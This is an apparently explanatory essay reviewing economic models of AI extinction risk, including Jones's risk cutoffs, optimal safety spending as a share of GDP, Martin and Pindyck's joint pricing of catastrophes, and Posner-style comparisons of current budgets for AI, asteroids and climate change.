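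This is a serious problem for the cautious results. With γ = 0.5 in the first model, the best policy is to use AI forever, because expected welfare keeps rising even though extinction eventually becomes certain. But the studies cover incomes that people have today, so they can't test the ceiling, which depends on whether utility levels off at 50 times the current US average. The fact that the formula favors using AI until everyone dies is also a fair reason to distrust it so far outside the range of the data.

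### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving mortality raises the cutoff far more than infinite wealth does, because the ceiling limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years of life. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both change how many years people live. With γ = 2, someone who would refuse a 10% risk of extinction in return for unlimited wealth should accept a risk of more than 25% for the chance to live to 200.

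Part of this result comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die each year, the population grows half a percentage point faster forever, and the model counts every additional person in full. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, by the blogger harsimony (2024), shows how much the cutoff depends on counting people this way. If AI brings infinite consumption and doubles population growth from 1% to 2%, the cutoff is 52%. If the value of additional people levels off as the population grows, the cutoff drops to 36% or 8%, depending on how quickly the value levels off. The 8% is close to Jones's cutoff for infinite consumption without lower mortality.

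Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoff. For γ = 2 and infinite consumption, Jones lowered the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future and later generations would have become rich anyway. If AI halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because r is 0.05% with AI and 0.55% without it, so the future with AI counts for about eleven times as much. In Jones's simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and there is no discounting. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, which would justify a 50% risk.

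Houlden describes a later version of Jones's second model that separates the rate at which individuals discount their own later years from the rate at which society discounts future generations. If individuals discount at 1% and face a 1% yearly risk of death, the value of a life is proportional to 1/0.02. Halving the risk of death raises this by a third, to 1/0.015, and makes a 25% risk of extinction acceptable. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) summarises the published results in similar terms. The cutoff is about 25% if mortality halves, even if society doesn't discount future generations at all. If mortality doesn't fall, the cutoff is "2% or less" for γ = 2 or 3, compared with 4.9% for γ = 2 in the 2023 paper. It probably fell because the later version gives more weight to later generations, whom ordinary growth would make rich without AI.

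### Waiting to learn

Neither of Jones's models lets society find out how dangerous AI is before it decides. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied a technology that society can adopt one sector at a time while it learns about the danger. In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of proving disastrous. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous, from 20% at the start to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40.

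The best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. In Jones's models, faster growth always strengthens the argument for using AI. In this model, faster growth can weaken that argument, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years of delay matter less. Faster growth weakens the argument only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. For less harmful uses, it speeds up adoption.

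In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the harm is lost output, up to five times what a sector produces, and people survive it. The equations require growth to stay below the discount rate, which is set at 4%, so they can't accommodate Jones's 10% growth. More importantly, the model assumes society learns just as fast whether or not it uses the technology. If the dangers of advanced AI only show up once people build and use it, they learn much less by waiting. The general argument for delay still applies to extinction, because extinction is irreversible.

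### Extinction and scattered deaths

Jones ends the 2023 paper with the caveat that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, since each person faces a 10% chance of dying in both cases. He writes that many people feel extinction is worse, and that taking this view could lower the cutoffs.

The equivalence holds because the second model makes total welfare proportional to the number of people and births a fixed share of the population, so a society that loses a tenth of its members never makes up the loss. Real populations can recover. Growiec and Prettner (2025) model the two risks separately and find that having children can partly or fully offset individual mortality but can't offset extinction, which leaves nobody to have them. This weakens the mortality result in particular, because its cutoffs of 25% to 30% come from trading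 deaths from disease one for one against deaths from extinction.

The trade looks better to someone who cares only about people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares AI to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise decline. The patient may die in surgery, but success would bring many more years of better health. Bostrom thinks it plausible that people alive today have a higher life expectancy if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. So the disagreement over the mortality result is partly about whether humanity's survival matters apart from the survival of people alive now, and the value of a statistical life can't settle that.

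### Nuclear weapons

Jones compares AI with another catastrophe only once in the 2023 paper, writing in the introduction that AI may pose risks "that exceed those from nuclear weapons". He doesn't calculate this. According to notes by Markus' Academy (2023) on a lecture he gave that May, Jones thought AI was fundamentally different from nuclear technology because its potential benefits are so large. The notes on the introduction to the lecture add that AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons and that its risks, like those of climate change, have fat tails, but they give no figures either.

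The risk cutoff can't be used to compare AI with other catastrophes. Asteroids and nuclear war both have a cutoff of zero because they bring neither growth nor longer lives. A cutoff of 4.9% for AI is the amount of risk its benefits would justify, and the actual risk could be far higher or lower. To rank AI against nuclear war, Jones would have needed the probability of each and the cost of reducing it, and the 2023 paper includes neither.

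## Since 2025: what to spend against AI risk, and against other catastrophes

The risk cutoffs deal with whether to use AI at all. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build it anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. In his model, the catastrophe is again the death of everyone. The risk arises only once, about ten years from now, and spending reduces it.

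### From Covid-19 to 5% of GDP

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mainly by cutting back on economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If it was reasonable to give up 4% of GDP to limit Covid deaths, it might be reasonable to spend a similar share on reducing AI risk.

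Jones doesn't put much weight on the comparison, since nobody showed that 4% was the right amount, and it may have been too little. In 2020, he and the economists Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that society should have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming it would kill 0.44% of people.

Lashkari points out that Covid deaths and the cost of preventing them were both fairly clear, while the danger from AI is speculative and the benefit of spending against it is uncertain. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves. Money that prevents extinction protects every country, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

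Jones's basic calculation, which doesn't rely on the pandemic, values a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the US produces per person in a year. Spread over two decades, that is $5,000 per person a year, or roughly 5% of GDP. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk. The right budget also depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

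### The model

Each person has an income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. Survivors enjoy a future worth V, discounted by β. Society chooses x to maximize

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV.

It should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much utility in lost consumption as it adds by making survival more likely. If s is the share of GDP spent on safety, this condition becomes

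s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Jones considers these values low, so he treats 1.8% of GDP as a rough minimum.

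For the full results he has to assume how δ falls with spending. In his baseline:

- The risk is 1% if society spends nothing.
- Money can remove at most half of the risk, however much society spends.
- Spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which takes the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would take it to 0.625%.
- Risk aversion γ is 2, and future generations count for nothing.

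The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also changes the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Lower value | Best share of GDP | Higher value | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
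| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes (50%) | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
| Years until the danger arrives (10) | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

Counting one future generation, as large as today's population, raises the share to 29.5%. This is the largest effect of any single change, because it triples the value of what extinction would destroy.

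Of the other assumptions, how much risk money can remove matters most. The total risk and the removable share affect the best budget only through their product, which is 0.5% in the baseline. A 5% risk of which only a tenth can be removed therefore justifies the same spending as a 0.5% risk that money could eliminate. If the product is below about 0.12%, the best budget is zero. The best budget is also smaller when spending works badly, because there is less reason to spend, and when it works very well, because less money is needed.

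Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the total risk evenly from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the other uncertain assumptions from similarly wide ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. He therefore concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, even for people who care nothing about future generations. With risks of up to 10%, the average best budget rises to 20.7% of GDP.

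Jones ended a talk in August 2025 by describing spending of $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of US GDP, as straightforward to justify. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he put 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year and called the right amount to spend "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The percentages in the table are hard to reconcile with a $10 million value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life.

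The mismatch seems to come from the length of the model's single period. The formula for the risk includes ten years of spending, but the condition for the best budget includes only one year of lost consumption. Including all ten years of lost consumption has the same effect on the best budget as making the risk ten times smaller, and the baseline budget falls to zero. By a rough recalculation, fewer than one in five of the simulations would justify any spending.

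The model can still support large budgets if the risk is high enough. After the correction, the 8.3% of GDP in the table's first row corresponds to a risk of 5%, not 0.5%, and 5% is the lower of the two medians in the survey of AI researchers. But the model no longer supports Jones's claim that a 1% risk is enough to justify large budgets, unless spending works much better than he assumes.

### How well would the money work?

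Nobody has measured how much AI risk a dollar of spending removes. Jones therefore varies the effectiveness of spending widely, and he accepts that the best budget is zero when the risk is low and spending does little. But he treats the possible values as equally likely, which implies only about a 15% chance that spending a whole year's GDP would remove less than 15% of the removable risk. Someone who doubts that safety research works would put that chance much higher.

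One can avoid the assumption by asking how much the spending would have to lower the risk to be worthwhile. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person. At $10 million per life, this is worth paying if it lowers the risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, which is about a twelfth of a 1% risk or a sixtieth of a 5% risk. Spending $100 billion a year for a decade only has to lower the risk by about 0.03 points. It is much easier to argue about whether spending could achieve these reductions than about what a whole year's GDP would achieve. The first measures might well lower the risk by more than Jones's curve implies, since a sensible programme would start with the cheapest and most useful ones.

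Spending may also be the wrong measure of what society would give up to reduce AI risk. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing it would affect how fast AI develops. If so, society would also give up some growth, a loss that Jones's earlier models include but this one leaves out.

### Can catastrophes be priced one at a time?

Jones writes that his method would work for other existential risks, such as asteroids, but he applies it only to AI. Martin and Pindyck show why assessing each danger separately can give the wrong answer. They measure both the benefit and the cost of averting a catastrophe as a share of consumption that society gives up permanently.

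Suppose society would give up 60% of consumption to avert catastrophe A and 20% to avert catastrophe B, while the actual costs are 20% and 10%. Each project passes its own cost-benefit test. With γ = 3, however, society should avert only A. To compare the projects, Martin and Pindyck convert each benefit w and cost τ into a change in utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1.

The benefit of averting A is 0.4^(−2) − 1 = 5.25. Averting B has a benefit of 0.56 and a cost of 0.23, a ratio of about 2.4. Once society averts A, averting B is worthwhile only if that ratio is more than 1 + 5.25 = 6.25, so it is not worthwhile.

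This happens because people expect to be poorer while A threatens them, so a further loss would hurt more. Once A is averted, averting B is worth only about 4% of consumption instead of 20%, but still costs 10%.

Society also can't simply rank the dangers and work down the list. In another example, with γ = 2, averting one catastrophe costs 33% of consumption and is worth 50%, while averting each of two others costs 20% and is worth 37.5%. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, but the best policy is to avert the other two and not the first.

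Martin and Pindyck also try their rule on seven dangers, with very rough estimates of cost, frequency and damage:

| Catastrophe | Cost of averting it | Benefit at γ = 2 | Avert it? | Benefit at γ = 4 | Avert it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
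| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

The benefit is larger than the cost in every row. Climate change and bioterrorism swap places as γ rises because more risk-averse people care more about rare, severe events. The assumed climate catastrophe comes once in 250 years and destroys 20% of consumption on average, while a bioterrorist attack comes every 25 years and destroys 3%.

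AI isn't among the seven catastrophes, and adding it would require changing the model, which deals with losses of consumption that people live through. Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into such losses by treating the death of a given share of the population as at least five times as bad as losing that share of consumption. Extinction would then count as losing at least 500% of consumption, which is impossible.

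Extinction also reverses one of their results. In their model, when γ is above 1, other dangers leave people poorer, which makes averting any particular danger more valuable. But a risk that everyone will die of something else makes averting that danger less valuable, because there is less future to protect. Jones would therefore account for other existential risks by discounting the future more heavily. He expects the effect to be small as long as those risks are small.

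The warning against pricing dangers separately matters most when budgets are very large, as they would be if governments spent 8% or 16% of GDP on AI safety. At today's levels, well below 0.1% of GDP, AI safety spending hardly changes the value of averting other catastrophes.

### One analysis for AI, pandemics and nuclear war

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* comes closest to a joint calculation. They argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which includes events short of human extinction.

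They use the philosopher Toby Ord's probability estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. Such a catastrophe would kill five-ninths of all people (5 billion out of 9 billion), so each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. That is close to Jones's baseline, but it covers three dangers combined.

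Shulman and Thornley then cost a package of measures for the US government at no more than $400 billion over the decade. They think it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points:

- An American's risk of death falls by 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.055 points.
- Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
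- Discounted at 7% for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only they are counted. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that it would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. If each life is also valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

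The figure of 0.1 points is a judgment, which Shulman and Thornley defend by saying that the package would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every thousand worlds that fit what we know. That is a modest requirement, but the best guess of 0.5 points would mean removing more than a quarter of the total risk. Even 0.1 points is optimistic by Jones's standards, because on his baseline curve $400 billion would lower the risk of death by about 0.005 points, less than a tenth as much.

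Their analysis also doesn't rank the three dangers. AI accounts for more than half of the combined risk, but they allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and another $10 billion for nuclear risk. Nearly $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemize is for biological threats. They argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing Covid-scale outbreaks. They estimate only one reduction in risk for the whole package, so readers can't tell whether another billion dollars would do more good against AI or against pandemics.

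### Posner's test on today's budgets

Chevalier used asteroid defence to check whether governments spend about as much as a standard value of life implies. The yearly probability of a strike that would destroy all or a large part of the US is about 2.4 in a million. Chevalier guesses that American efforts have halved this probability for about $3 billion. Over ten years, that saves some 4,000 American lives on average, at roughly $750,000 each, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million, adjusted for the ten-year wait.

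The asteroid budget shows no sign that people feel extinction is worse than scattered deaths, although Jones wrote in 2023 that many do. Chevalier suggests that people may care less about extinction than about the sum of individual deaths, or that voters find small probabilities hard to judge.

Posner's inverse test uses similar figures but divides yearly spending by the loss to solve for the probability. The table applies the test to AI, asteroids and climate change. In every row, the loss is the death of all 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, or $3.4 quadrillion in total.

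| Danger | Yearly spending | Implied yearly probability (own arithmetic) | Probability for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $1.8 billion | 1 in 1.9 million | 1 in 1,000 (Jones's baseline) |
| Asteroids | $340 million | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 400,000 (Chevalier) |
| Climate change | $190 billion to $370 billion | 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 40,000 (Weitzman's illustrative 0.5% over two centuries) |

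The AI figure is the total that the main private funders expect to give in 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The 2025 total was about $550 million. For asteroids, The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that Congress approved $300 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for them. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested the remaining $40 million or so for the rest of planetary defence. The climate range uses Lashkari's estimate of current US spending, 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

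The comparison probability is about 1,900 times the implied probability for AI and about 25 times for asteroids, but lower than the implied probability for climate change. Part of the AI gap arises because the funders' total leaves out spending by companies and governments, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The total also counts some grants twice. If true spending on AI were ten times higher, the comparison probability would still be about 190 times the implied one.

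The climate row overstates spending on insurance against extinction, because most of that money would be worth spending to limit ordinary damage from warming even if there were no chance of extinction. The probabilities being compared also differ in quality, since Chevalier's comes from estimates of how often asteroids of different sizes strike, while those of Jones and Weitzman are assumptions.

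Like Posner's calculations, the table leaves out what the next dollar would achieve, so a 1,900-fold gap doesn't show that the next dollar should go to AI safety. Asteroid defence at least has a method that works, since NASA changed an asteroid's path with a spacecraft in a 2022 test.
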